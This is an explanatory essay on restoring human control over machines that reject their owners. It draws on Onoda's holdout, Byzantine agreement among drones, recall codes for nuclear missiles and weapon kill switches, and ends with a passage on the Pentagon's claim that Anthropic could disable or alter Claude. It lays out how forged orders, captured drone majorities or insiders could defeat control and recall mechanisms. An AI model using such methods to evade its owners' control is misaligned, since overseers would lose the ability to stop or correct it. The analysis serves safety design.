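Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, arrived on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 and kept fighting there until March 1974. *Final straggler* (Dash, 2015) quotes his last orders. The army would come back for him, though it might take three years or five, and until then he was to keep leading his men as long as one was left. The orders as quoted included no end date and no way to recognise a cancellation.

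Goodreads' *No Surrender Quotes* includes passages from Onoda's memoir about how he judged the messages that reached him. When an aircraft dropped leaflets with a surrender order from General Yamashita, Onoda doubted the order partly because it promised "hygienic succor" to those who surrendered. Later his brother came to the island and spoke to him through a microphone. From about 150 yards away, Onoda thought the voice was identical to his brother's, but he concluded that the enemy had found a superb impersonator. When the man went off key while singing, Onoda took this as confirmation. He also read newspapers but assumed that American agents had removed any news of Japan's continuing war.

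Dash writes that Onoda and his companions killed 30 islanders and wounded 100. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* (2014) mentions only "several" deaths and dozens of injuries, and describes the bitterness they left behind.

In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and told him the war was over, but Onoda refused to leave. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiroo Onoda dies at 91; last Japanese soldier to surrender after WWII*, the Japanese government then found his former superior, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, and flew him to Lubang to deliver the order in person. Langbart (2023), in *Onoda of the Jungle*, an account from the US National Archives, confirms that Onoda surrendered when his commanding officer came and relieved him of duty.

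Bayes' rule helps explain why the earlier appeals failed. Let *p* be the chance that a message is genuine, as judged before the listener examines it, and let *r* be how many times more likely its details are in a genuine message than in a forgery. After the listener examines it, the chance is *pr*/(*pr* + 1 − *p*). If *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is 20, the chance rises to 69 per cent. If the listener believes the enemy can imitate anything, *r* is 1, and the chance stays at 10 per cent however many messages arrive. Onoda took a perfect voice as a sign of the enemy's skill and a flawed song as the enemy's mistake, so nothing his brother did could have persuaded him.

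A valid signature normally makes *r* very large. But if the boat assumes that an enemy has the private key, it can't use the signature to tell a genuine order from a forged one. Like Onoda, it continues under its last order, and a genuine cancellation fails along with the forged ones.

The boat differs from Onoda in other ways. Onoda still accepted one credential, his commander in person, while a boat that has lost its owner's key may accept none. He also judged messages by their content. A signature check does not, so neither clumsy wording nor a familiar voice would affect whether the boat accepts an order.

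A person may also have reasons to continue that are unrelated to authentication. Asked why he held out so long, Onoda once said "I am very competitive", according to WGBH's *Japanese Soldier Who Fought On For 29 Years After WWII Dies* (2014). Shoichi Yokoi, a Japanese sergeant who hid on Guam until 1972, had known for 20 years that the war was over. Dash says he stayed hidden because he feared execution as a deserter. Onoda wrote his memoir after surrendering, when he had good reason to present the killings as an honest mistake about the war. A boat's log, if nobody had tampered with it, could show whether an order arrived and which check it failed.

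### When a machine certifies its own health

A boat that accepts nothing from outside can still test itself, for example by comparing a hash of its firmware with a stored value. But the computer being tested also reports the result, so an intruder who controls it can make it report a match. With attestation, someone elsewhere judges the evidence.

Trusted hardware that checks the firmware at startup is harder to fool, but it compares the firmware with the last version the navy approved. If the navy has since found a dangerous flaw in that version, that version will still pass the check.

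The mistake matters more if the boat can act on its own certificate. Suppose its designers, worried about long periods of jamming, let it extend its permit whenever it passes a self-test. An intruder who controls the test could extend the permit indefinitely. Even without an intruder, a healthy boat would pass every time, so its permit would never lapse.

### Ten drones, three traitors

Machines in a group can check one another instead. Suppose ten drones are out of contact with their owner and must agree on what to do, but an enemy controls some of them. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many such traitors a group can tolerate when they may lie, stay silent or tell different members different things.

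"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a group in which one member sends an order to the others. All the loyal members must follow the same order, and if the sender is loyal, it must be the order that was sent. Three members cannot guarantee this if one is a traitor. Suppose drone A tells B to attack, but C reports that A told it to retreat. Either C is lying or A sent two different orders, and B cannot tell which. Because A might be loyal, B must attack whenever A tells it to, whatever C reports. By the same reasoning, C must retreat whenever A tells it to. If A is the traitor, it can therefore make B and C do different things by sending them different orders.

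In general, a group of *n* members can tolerate *f* traitors only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Ten drones can tolerate three traitors, because 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, but tolerating four would take 13. If a procedure let ten drones tolerate four traitors, three computers could run it by simulating groups of four, three and three drones. One traitor among the computers would control at most four simulated drones, which the procedure could tolerate. The three computers would then have solved the problem with one traitor, which is impossible.

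When ten drones vote and *f* of them are traitors that may stay silent, each drone can count on only 10 − *f* answers, including its own. Two drones may base their decisions on different sets of answers, but at least 10 − 2*f* drones will appear in both sets. With three traitors, the overlap is at least four drones, so at least one is loyal and gave both the same answer. With four traitors, the overlap may be only two drones, and both could be traitors that gave each drone a different answer.

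The original procedure requires many messages. For ten drones, three of them traitors, it takes four rounds, and the last round alone can require 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to settle one order. Later procedures need far fewer. Jamming reduces the number of traitors the group can tolerate, because a broken link between two drones looks the same as a fault in one of them. If jamming cuts off one loyal drone, the group is guaranteed to tolerate only two traitors.

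Signatures remove the one-third limit on traitors. If A signs both "attack" and "retreat", B and C can compare the two orders and see that A is the traitor. Lamport and his co-authors proved that signed messages allow agreement with any number of traitors, even if the traitors forge one another's signatures. The loyal drones must still be able to reach one another and detect missing messages. Detecting them requires a maximum delivery time and closely matched clocks. Jamming can delay messages past that maximum, and false satellite time signals can put the clocks out of step.

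### What agreement leaves out

Perfect agreement among the drones does not keep them under human control. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method can guarantee only that all working processors use the same input, and that input may be meaningless.

Suppose none of the ten drones is a traitor (*f* = 0), but the key they use to check the owner's orders expired yesterday. When the owner sends a genuine order to land, all ten vote to reject it and keep flying. Adding more drones with the same expired key would not help.

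Onoda's group had the same weakness. It began with four men, which by the formula is enough to tolerate one traitor. Yuichi Akatsu left in 1949, and Onoda regarded him as a deserter. The war had already ended, but the other three agreed with one another and kept fighting, so by their count Akatsu was the faulty member.

The owner can keep authority by using the group only to pass on and compare orders signed ashore. The drones need a default action for when no order arrives. Lamport's procedure uses "retreat", but the drones would agree just as reliably on "continue" if the designer had chosen that. An enemy who captures the only drone with a long-range radio can withhold every order from the other nine.

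### Captured members that vouch for false ones

The formula assumes a fixed membership, but a fleet that issues its own keys can add members, and an enemy can exploit this. Suppose a new drone may join a fleet of ten once four existing members sign for it. Three captured drones could not admit a false one by themselves, but four could admit five and hold nine of the 15 places. If four signatures are also enough to expel a member, they could expel the six loyal drones instead.

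Requiring seven signatures would stop four captured drones from doing either. But if the fleet lost four of its ten members, the remaining six could not admit a genuine replacement. If the shore station counts as an ordinary member, a large enough group of drones can also expel their owner.

A safer rule would let the fleet suspend a suspect drone, but only the owner could admit new drones or change the shore station's key. Captured drones could still suspend loyal ones, but they could not add false members. However, the fleet could not replace its losses until it regained contact.

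### Ways to regain control

A locked-out machine stops when it runs out of fuel, whatever caused the lockout, but getting it to accept orders again is harder. The table compares two remedies: a restart after a complete loss of power and a sealed recovery key.

| Why the machine rejects its owner | Does a restart restore control? | Does a recovery key restore control? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's key has expired or disappeared | No, the machine still has no valid key | Yes, if the machine can still check it |
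| The receiver has failed | Sometimes, as with Galaxy 15 in 2010 | No |
| The owner no longer exists | No | Only if someone has inherited it |
| The fleet has replaced the owner's key | Only if the restart brings back the original | Yes, if the fleet cannot replace this key too |
| A rule rejects all outside messages | Only if the restart clears the rule | Only if the rule makes an exception for it |

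Galaxy 15 recovered after it lost power, but nobody could predict when that would happen. In May 2010, Intelsat and others expected the satellite to lose its lock on Earth in late July or early August. Clark (2010) reports in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* that this happened only in mid-December. Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010) explains that time in Earth's shadow had slowed the process that would force a shutdown. Clark (2011) reports in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* that the spinning wheels that kept the satellite pointed could eventually absorb no more momentum, so it turned away from the Sun and its battery ran down. According to SpaceRef's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*, the command unit then reset as designed.

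A machine that can recharge or refuel may keep running for years, as Onoda lived for decades on stolen rice and cattle. A timer that cuts the power on a fixed date would be more predictable than waiting for the power to run out. But making power easier to interrupt also helps an enemy. If Intelsat's signals had shut down Galaxy 15 in May, anyone with a strong enough transmitter could have tried the same on similar satellites.

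A switch on the patrol boat's hull could stop the engine and lock the weapons without checking who pressed it. An enemy could press it too, but anyone who has boarded the boat can already cut its wires, so the switch adds little risk if it only halts the boat and cannot load new orders or software. Reaching the switch is the harder problem, because an armed boat that no longer recognises its owner may fire on the recovery crew. Onoda later wrote that he might have shot Suzuki if Suzuki had not been wearing thick socks with his sandals, which no islander would have done.

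Nobody can walk up to a satellite, but another spacecraft might reach it. The Space Review describes a 2007 test in which two American spacecraft docked, transferred fuel and changed a battery. A similar craft could tow or repair a satellite like Galaxy 15. It could also disable someone else's satellite, so other countries might see it as a weapon.

**A sealed recovery key** works at a distance, but a thief could use it too. The navy can limit the damage by using a single-use code that only halts the boat. The boat would store a one-way function of the code in permanent memory, where neither an expiry date nor a vote by the fleet could remove it. Neither a thief nor the navy could use the code to send the boat on a new mission, so the navy would still have to collect the boat and load new keys by cable.

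**Recognition in person.** Taniguchi's visit succeeded where leaflets, newspapers and a brother's voice had failed. For a machine, the equivalent might be a technician who plugs in a device holding a secret key. An enemy would then need both the device and access to the machine, but could get both by capturing the technician.

Signs of identity that do not depend on a secret are easier to imitate. In December 1974, 11 Indonesian soldiers went to fetch Teruo Nakamura, the last known Japanese straggler, from the island of Morotai. Dash writes that they had memorised the Japanese national anthem and sang it as they came out of the jungle. Soldiers who meant to harm him could have learned the same song.

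## Why have armed forces refused a recall for their own missiles?

A nuclear-armed missile accepts no commands after launch, so its owner cannot turn it back, disarm it or blow it up. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, write in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024) that officials deliberately chose this design because they feared an enemy could disable the weapons with hostile radio signals. They put the flight time to Russia at about 30 minutes for an intercontinental ballistic missile launched from the United States, and about half that for a missile launched from a submarine.

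The Air Force recognised this drawback early on. In a 1958 US Air Force memorandum, its Chief of Staff explained why he would respond to an uncertain radar warning by sending up bombers, which turned for home unless they received a "go" word. Missiles "could not be turned back" if the alarm was false. At about the same time, the Air Force was planning a missile force that it could launch within minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US documents.

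For every test launch, the Air Force fits its current ICBM, the Minuteman III, with equipment that can destroy it in flight. The physicist von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, reports that missiles with nuclear warheads carry no such device, because the destruct code might leak to an enemy.

### The case against a recall code

The best-known statement of the military's reasons comes from Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, which Allen and Levin quote. According to Schlosser, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) would not put destruct mechanisms on its armed missiles because it feared that the Soviets could learn to trigger every one of them after launch. Allen and Levin also quote General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, on the danger that well-informed agents could "dud" the weapon. They present this as a warning about recall mechanisms,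 but the words they quote do not mention recall and would apply equally to a lock on launching.

There may never have been a formal study of controlling nuclear weapons after launch. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and asked former officials, including two defence secretaries and a CIA director, but found no official study. He describes the search in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990).

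The military's argument is strong even so. The United States has about 400 ICBMs. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the country can expect to lose about four, which hardly matters. Now suppose the missiles are perfect, but there is a 1 per cent chance that an enemy has stolen a code that destroys them all. The average loss is still four missiles, but there is now a 1 in 100 chance of losing the entire force in the middle of a nuclear war. The United States might not know about the theft, just as its Navy did not know for at least 17 years that John Walker was selling its cipher keys.

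Even without a working code, enemy leaders may risk an attack they would otherwise have ruled out if they wrongly believe they can destroy the missiles in flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a study of the safety of the first Minuteman missiles, lists two questions one after the other: how to convince the enemy of the system's "strength, inevitability and survivability", and how to convince the enemy and America's allies that it will not launch by accident. A recall would help with the second but make the first somewhat harder.

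Recall also requires a receiver, an antenna and a way to destroy the weapon, all of which can fail. The risk of failure is the weakest of the military's objections, because if the new equipment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a healthy missile, a force of 400 would lose fewer than one on average. The greater worry is that an attacker could exploit the receiver. Allen and Levin note that strategic missiles, unlike many civilian rockets, have no radio link. Futter (2016) reports in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* that senior US officials were considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems before launch, which gave them good reason to expect similar attacks from others.

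### Locks that work only before launch

Armed forces also resisted locks on launching, such as the permissive action link (PAL), which keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. Early PALs had a four-digit code, and each of two custodians knew only two digits. After they entered it, the lock took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to open.

The US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all opposed the locks now known as permissive action links. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. The Kennedy administration went ahead with the locks anyway, mainly to secure American weapons in Europe. The locks' developers had first called them "prescribed action links", but changed the name to "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive.

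The 1961 committee wanted a similar safeguard for Minuteman that would keep every missile disabled until a separate enabling order arrived. It had considered stationing someone with a switch beside each silo, but the Air Force estimated that this would double the operating cost over five years.

It also found a dangerous flaw in the existing stop order. A missile normally needed launch orders from two control centres to fire. If one centre sent a launch order and another then inhibited it, the missile stayed primed, and one more launch order from a different centre would fire it. Only a visit to the silo returned the system to normal. The committee wanted the inhibit order to reset the missile automatically after a short delay. It did not want any one officer to be able to block a launch permanently, which is a smaller version of the fear that a recall code raises.

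A force that dislikes a lock can also install it and then make it useless. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who wrote that Strategic Air Command quietly set the locks on Minuteman missiles to all zeros, so that everyone knew the combination. Robert McNamara, who had ordered the locks as defence secretary and considered them essential, told Blair he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". The Air Force disputes Blair's account.

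Navies also objected to the lock because a submarine on patrol is often out of contact, and an enemy's first strike might kill everyone who could send it the code. The lock would then cause a false stop after the kind of attack the submarine exists to deter. In 1990, according to Frankel, thousands of nuclear weapons on US naval vessels still had no PALs, and the Navy relied entirely on procedures to prevent an unauthorised launch.

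American submarine crews now need a code from outside the submarine to launch their missiles. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) explain in *Right of Launch* that the launch order contains an unlock code, which the crew compares with one in a safe before two senior officers take out the firing key. For a limited strike, the president can send a code that unlocks only certain missiles for certain targets.

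A president who expects to lose contact may instead send a universal code that unlocks every weapon. If the president then decides against further strikes, crews can still launch them until someone physically delivers new codes. That often takes a full day at an ICBM base, and it can take days or weeks for a submarine, which must first return to port. The locks have no effect on a missile already in flight.

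### British submarines

Britain keeps at least one submarine armed with Trident missiles on patrol at all times, and its crew needs no code from ashore to fire them. Officers use material kept on board to check that the prime minister's order is authentic, and several people must act together to launch. If Britain has been destroyed, the captain opens a letter of instructions that the prime minister wrote in advance.

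Britain chose to rely on procedure decades ago. In 2007 the BBC reported on papers from the 1960s in which Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended permissive action links (PALs) for British weapons. The Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest its officers might defy clear orders.

Crew procedures protect well against one rogue officer, but not against a crew that agrees to fire without orders or is deceived by a forged one. Requiring a code sent from outside the submarine would stop a crew from firing on its own and make it much harder to deceive a crew with a forged order. But a country that may have only one armed submarine at sea could lose its whole deterrent if the code failed to arrive. Britain has announced no plan to add such a code or a way to destroy armed missiles after launch.

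### Frankel's design for a recall

Frankel began with the 1971 Accidents Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised that the country whose weapon was involved would make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel thought this second promise remarkable because, in the following two decades, the United States had deployed nothing that could destroy or divert a missile launched by mistake.

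The agreement does not clearly oblige either country to build such a system. A government with no means of destroying its missile could argue that a telephone warning was the most it could do. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, described the obligation as one to make "every feasible effort", and Frankel's answer was to show that much more was feasible. His system, which he called a destructive action link, would work as follows:

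1. Radars, sensors near the silos and infrared satellites detect the launch. Cruise missiles are too cool for the satellites to see, so each carries a small transmitter that announces its own launch, after a delay that hides where it came from.
2. A control centre checks whether anyone authorised the launch. Only people with the authority to launch can order the missile's destruction. If they delegate one power to a lower command, they must delegate the other too.
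3. The centre sends a destruct code through satellites in high orbit. Two or three of them would cover most flight paths.
4. A receiver on the re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries the warhead, compares the code with its own copy and destroys the weapon if they match.
5. The centre tells the target country where the missile is and when to watch for its destruction.

Frankel calculated that a satellite would need a transmitter of only 12 watts to send the codes. He allowed for 50 different 32-bit codes, each sent six times, for a total of 9,600 bits. The transmission would last ten minutes, but the channel would be silent for nine-tenths of that time, so the bits had to go out in 60 seconds, or 160 a second. An enemy could jam a signal from such a weak transmitter, but after an accidental launch the target country would also want the code to arrive.

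It is harder to destroy the weapon in a way that convinces the target country. Switching off the warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but the target country would still see a missile approaching and might retaliate. There would often be too little time to destroy the rocket during its powered ascent, which lasts only about five minutes, because someone must first establish that the launch was a mistake. Frankel therefore preferred to destroy the re-entry vehicles in space. Each vehicle would need its own receiver, and a US Trident missile carries about four.

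An ordinary explosive might do this, but an owner could fake the explosion and leave the warhead intact. Frankel suggested setting off the warhead itself at very low yield near the top of its path, where satellites could confirm it by its X-rays. That would be persuasive, but the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere also forbids any nuclear explosion in outer space, so the two countries would have needed to agree on an exception. A cruise missile is easier to deal with, because its computer could disarm the warhead, climb to where radar can see it, and fly out over an ocean.

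### Guessing the code

Frankel's destruct code is a random number that works only on the missile that stores the same number. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible values. If the missile accepts only 100 tries, an enemy has about a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing it.

If all 400 ICBMs shared one code, the chance of an enemy guessing it would also be the chance of losing all of them. With a different code in each missile, an enemy broadcasting 100 guesses to the whole force would have about a 1 in 107,000 chance of destroying at least one missile, and practically no chance of destroying them all.

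The limit on tries is essential because the code is so short. Without it, a transmitter sending a million bits a second could try about 47 million codes in 25 minutes and have a better than 1 per cent chance of finding the right one. But the limit also lets an attacker block a recall by using up the 100 tries before the owner sends the real code. A 128-bit code would make guessing impractical even without a limit, and would still take less than a second to send on Frankel's slow link.

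These odds measure only the danger that Frankel's calculation includes. The 1961 committee had seen similarly tiny odds of an accidental Minuteman launch and considered them nearly meaningless, because the engineers were much more likely to have overlooked the worst way the system could fail.

### Stealing the code

Theft of the launch codes is the more serious danger. The committee had found, for example, that one person could reach the decoders in the silos during maintenance and learn the codes. With enough time, that person could fire an entire squadron of 50 missiles. The committee recommended decoders that erased their codes as soon as anyone opened the equipment.

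Frankel proposed changing the destruct codes regularly. The missile would generate a new random code and send it to the control centre, disguised with a random key that both already held and would use only once. In his six-digit example, the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The missile compares them digit by digit, writes 1 where they agree and 0 where they differ, and sends the result, 010011. The centre repeats the comparison with its copy of the key and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the new code unless a spy has copied the key.

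A spy at one missile field could steal the codes for only a small part of the force. Headquarters is a better target for a spy, so Frankel suggested keeping the codes in several protected centres, each holding only some of them. He also suggested splitting each code between centres, so that a chosen number of pieces would be enough to rebuild it, as with the navy's shared key.

If the owner split a 32-bit code by cutting it in half, a thief with one half would have only 65,536 possibilities left for the other, and about a 1 in 655 chance of guessing it in 100 tries. Shamir's method avoids this because fewer pieces than the required number reveal nothing about the code. The missile could also store only the output of a one-way function of its code, as the patrol boat can.

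All this makes theft less likely, but Frankel acknowledged that no general principle could reduce the chance of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all.

### The disable code

Frankel proposed a second code that permanently switches off the destruct circuit. The circuit stays on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the president has irrevocably decided on war, the control centre sends the disable code, after which even a genuine destruct code has no effect. Nobody can switch the circuit back on by radio, so an enemy who has stolen every destruct code cannot use them.

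| Situation | Destruct circuit on | Destruct circuit switched off |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy has stolen the destruct code | The enemy can destroy the missile | The stolen code is useless |
| A crew launches without authority | The owner can destroy the missile | Nobody can |
| The president launches by mistake | The owner can destroy the missile | Nobody can |

Switching off the destruct circuit in a deliberate war is a good answer to the military's main objection, which is the fear of losing the whole force in such a war. The code that switches the circuit off is best sent before launch, when it can reach a silo by cable. After launch it has to travel by radio, and an enemy who jammed it could then use a stolen destruct code.

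Frankel suggested keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command, even if the power to launch moved lower. Headquarters could then still destroy a missile that a lower command had fired because of a misunderstanding. If an attack destroyed headquarters, however, the surviving commanders could launch their missiles but could not protect them from a stolen destruct code.

An enemy who forged or stole the disable code would gain little, because the missiles would still work and would be as impossible to recall as they are today. The code would be far more useful to insiders planning an unauthorised launch, since they could use it to make sure that nobody stopped the missiles. In peacetime the owner has some protection against this, because Frankel's control centre checks each circuit periodically. It would detect a disabled circuit, and a technician could reset it by hand, but insiders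 who used the code minutes before launching would escape the check.

The disable code is least helpful when a president launches on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed. If the warning might be false, the circuit should stay on so that the president can still destroy the missiles, and Frankel specifically excluded such launches from his rule for sending the code. But if the warning is real, the enemy has every reason to use any codes it has stolen during those same minutes. Without knowing whether the warning is real, the president must choose between leaving the circuit on in case the launch was a mistake and turning it off in case the enemy has the codes.

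### Submariners and brinkmanship

Frankel discussed his proposal with retired submarine commanders. They were "implacably opposed" to PALs and extremely uncomfortable with destruct devices, mainly because these might make the weapons more complex and less reliable. When forced to choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct devices. A PAL can prevent a commander from firing, whereas a recall takes effect only after he has done his job. Frankel hoped this would make recall easier for navies to accept, although he conceded that PALs would be much cheaper.

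Frankel also considered the objection that recall would encourage recklessness, because a president who could destroy missiles in flight might launch them as a threat and "play chicken" with the other side. He replied that 40 years of nuclear history hardly suggested this was realistic. That history is weak evidence, though, because no leader in those years had missiles that could be recalled.

Launching missiles as a bluff, with the intention of recalling them, would be very dangerous because the target country would see an attack under way and might launch its own missiles before the recall came. The more likely problem is that a president with no intention of bluffing would respond to an ambiguous warning by launching sooner, because the decision no longer seemed final.

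Frankel treated part of this effect as an advantage. An enemy may doubt that a president would launch on warning with only a few minutes to decide. Recall would add about 20 minutes of flight time in which to check the warning, which makes the threat more credible and so, in his view, a better deterrent. But a president with those extra 20 minutes would also be more likely to launch on a false alarm, and the outcome would then depend on whether the recall worked and whether the other side waited for it.

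### The argument in 2024

In September 2024 von Hippel returned to the issue in the journal *Arms Control Today*. He pointed out that any of five underground control centres, or an aircraft, can launch each Minuteman, but "not a single system" exists to deal with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. He cited Frankel's article as saying that the chance of the destruct code leaking could be made infinitesimal. This overstates Frankel's claim, because the tiny odds Frankel calculated were for guessing the code.

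Costlow (2024), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, objected in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* that von Hippel had ignored many safeguards. He noted that every control centre and the aircraft can also issue "inhibit launch" orders. The missiles have manual locks and safing pins, and the Air Force runs studies in which its own staff look for ways to launch a missile without authority. He also defended the option of launching under attack, arguing that an enemy has less reason to attack silos if it might hit only empty ones.

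Costlow was right to dispute the claim of "not a single system" as it applies to unauthorised launches, but all the safeguards he listed work before launch. Blair and colleagues estimate that ICBM crews take two to seven minutes to arm, target and fire their missiles after receiving an order, so an inhibit order has to arrive within that time.

In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) replied that he was concerned with a launch that a president orders by mistake, with less than ten minutes to decide, rather than an unauthorised launch. Locks and codes do not help against a mistaken order, because the order is genuine and will pass every check.

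False warnings have lasted long enough for a recall to matter. Von Hippel quotes Blair on the two most frightening cases, in which the early-warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the three the procedure allowed. The crews lost their jobs for it. Any missile launched on such a warning would still have been in flight when the crew cancelled the alarm.

Allen and Levin made the case for recall in the same month. They argued that officials had "grossly underestimated" how well engineers can now protect a radio link, and wanted a one-way abort channel in Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman. They said satellites could reach the missile for all but about the last minute of its flight, when hot gas around the re-entry vehicle blocks radio signals. At 50 bits a second, which they consider more than sufficient, a 256-bit code would take about five seconds to send.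 They would load the codes immediately before launch to give a spy less time to steal them. But they say much less than Frankel about a trusted insider with access to the codes, and the target country could not see whether one of their options, disarming the warhead, had been carried out.

Von Hippel wants to cancel Sentinel and remove the silo-based missiles. Submarine missiles are no easier to recall, but submarines at sea can survive a first strike, so a president would not have to fire their missiles before knowing whether the attack was real.

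## Why do armed forces object to a supplier's off switch?

Armed forces refuse to have recall codes in their own missiles because an enemy might steal them. If the supplier holds the code, an outsider has it from the day of delivery. A navy may therefore badly want a way to halt its own patrol boat and still refuse to buy a boat that the shipyard can halt.

Calling a stop "missed" or "false" assumes that the machine has one rightful owner. When a weapon is sold, both the seller and the buyer may claim a say in how it is used. If the seller's government halts a navy's boat to prevent an attack it considers unlawful, the seller would call the stop successful and the navy would call it false.

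### Weapons that expire

In the summer of 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured Mosul, Iraq, and enough American equipment for three army divisions, including tanks and helicopters. It then used these weapons to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. The United States responded with air strikes and sent more weapons to the Kurds. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, argued in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that it was time to consider building in a way to disable such weapons remotely.

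The simplest version of his idea is to give any weapon with onboard electronics a time-limited permit, renewed by coded satellite signals. Renewals would arrive routinely unless, for example, someone had stolen the weapon. ISIS took Mosul in June and the dam in August, so a 30-day permit would have expired in between if whoever sent the renewals had known which vehicles ISIS had captured.

Zittrain thought it simplest to give the switch to the country that receives the weapons. Leaving it with the supplying government would be more radical, because weapons would become a service rather than a product. He expected many buyers to go elsewhere in that case, though some might find no other willing seller. He also imagined giving the switch to the UN Security Council, which could use it only after a vote. A single veto would then block a shutdown, or would disarm the buyer if the weapons instead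 needed the Council to vote for each renewal to keep them working.

The buyer and the supplier could also hold one renewal key each. If the weapon needs both renewals, either party can shut it down by withholding its own. If it needs only one, the supplier can't disarm the buyer, but the weapon still shuts down if both regard it as stolen and stop renewing it. That second arrangement would have been enough at Mosul, where Washington and Baghdad both wanted the captured tanks to stop. However, a thief who obtained either key could keep a stolen tank running.

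### Bypass, jamming and trust

The security expert Bruce Schneier linked to the proposal in *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, and most of the readers who commented disliked it. Their comments are informal and often rude, but several of the technical objections are sound.

One reader argued that nobody can stop a person who holds a weapon for long enough from modifying it. The switch would therefore work once, as a surprise, and surviving enemies would remove it from whatever they captured next. Captors could defeat CIDER's timer in the same way. How easily they could do this depends on how much the weapon relies on software. Another reader pointed out that most munitions need only a mechanical or electrical trigger, which an adult with hand tools could replace. Removing such controls from a combat aircraft that can't fly without its computers would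 be much harder.

The same critic expected that an enemy would eventually learn to forge the shutdown order, through a software flaw, a bribe or a break-in at the contractor, and that troops who survived such an attack would disable the switches on their own weapons. If weapons instead need a permit that expires unless renewed, an enemy has no shutdown order to forge but can still stop them by blocking renewals.

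Zittrain mentioned a foreign policy analyst's suggestion that Stinger anti-aircraft missiles for Syrian rebels should use GPS to work only in that war. A reader named John Schilling replied that GPS jammers cost as little as a couple hundred dollars. If the missile won't fire without a GPS signal, the Syrian government can disable it with a jammer. If it fires anyway, a terrorist in Newark can use a jammer to get around the restriction. Schilling also asked what would power the missile's clock, since missiles may sit in a bunker for twenty years, completely switched off, and then have to work at short notice. A missile could get the time from a signed radio message when a soldier turns it on, but that would require contact when it is least certain.

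Soldiers also have to trust the weapon. One reader wrote that a lock would leave the weapon in a constant "maybe" state. Another recalled that during the 1991 Gulf War, the United States had to stop deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals because its own troops were short of military receivers and had bought civilian ones.

Zittrain had anticipated the main worry, that the switch might activate when it should not. He noted that tanks start without a key because crews lose keys in battle. He also warned that governments that trusted the switches might export more weapons, which would leave the world worse off than before if the switches proved easy to bypass.

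### The F-35

One of Schneier's readers said the F-35, an American fighter that many allied countries fly, has enough software for an off switch to work. He then asked which country would buy a weapon that the United States could disarm whenever it wanted.

European politicians raised a similar concern in March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. Press reports speculated that the F-35 contained a hidden kill switch, but nobody in the debate produced evidence of one. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that one existed, and Belgian and Swiss defence officials said they knew of no such device.

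The evidence that operators depend on American support is much better. The aircraft uses mission data files to recognise enemy radars and other threats, which need regular revision as the threats change. Most operators rely on laboratories in the United States for these files. They also need American software updates and draw spare parts from a shared pool that the United States manages.

Withholding this support would gradually ground a fleet, though it would not bring down an aircraft in flight. If a lack of spares put 3 per cent of the remaining aircraft out of action each week, 67 per cent of the fleet could still fly after three months and 45 per cent after six. This is a slow form of override, so the buyer has time to find other suppliers or settle the quarrel, which a live switch would not allow. The buyer can also prepare by stockpiling parts and learning to write its own mission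 data, but stocks of parts that nobody else makes will eventually run out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public argument about a supplier's control concerns Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which can answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms let the model analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

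In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a risk under two different laws.

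The Pentagon justified the designation in a memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He described the model as a black box that might contain hidden biases or back doors.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

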